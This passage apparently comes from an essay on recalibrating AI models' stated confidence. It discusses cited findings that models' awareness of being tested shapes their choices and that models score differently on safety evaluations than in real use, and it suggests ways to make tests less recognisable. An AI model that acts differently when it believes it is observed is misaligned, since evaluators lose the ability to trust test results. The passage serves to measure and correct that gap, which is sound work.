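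A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points to a more telling figure in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal states, and a judge then rated whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema notes that the report gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

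Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so models can't be assumed to behave better when they think someone is testing them. The gap was largest for models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was about. Neither study measured stated confidence, so they don't show whether a model will be more or less confident in a test.

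Either difference would make a recalibration map inaccurate. If a model gives probabilities too close to 50% only when questions look like a test, a slope of √3 fitted to its test answers will raise an accurate 80% in ordinary use to 92%. The user would still see good results on new test questions, because the model's probabilities would be too close to 50% on those as well.

To check for this, the user can take real requests from the model's ordinary work, repeat them in the test setting, and compare the stated confidence. This is another paired comparison, so about 31 requests are enough to detect a five-point shift if the differences vary by ten points. The disclosure test has a similar weakness, since a prompt that explains a recalibration map may itself look like an experiment. The test is less obvious if the description appears where a model would normally find it, such as in the documentation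 of a tool it uses.

The better solution is to fit the map to confidence stated in real use. The user records the model's stated confidence as it works, then has someone check a random sample of its answers. For a five-point error around 80%, this again takes about 500 checked answers. The sample should include answers that the user rejected, because a map fitted only to accepted ones would have no data below the approval threshold.
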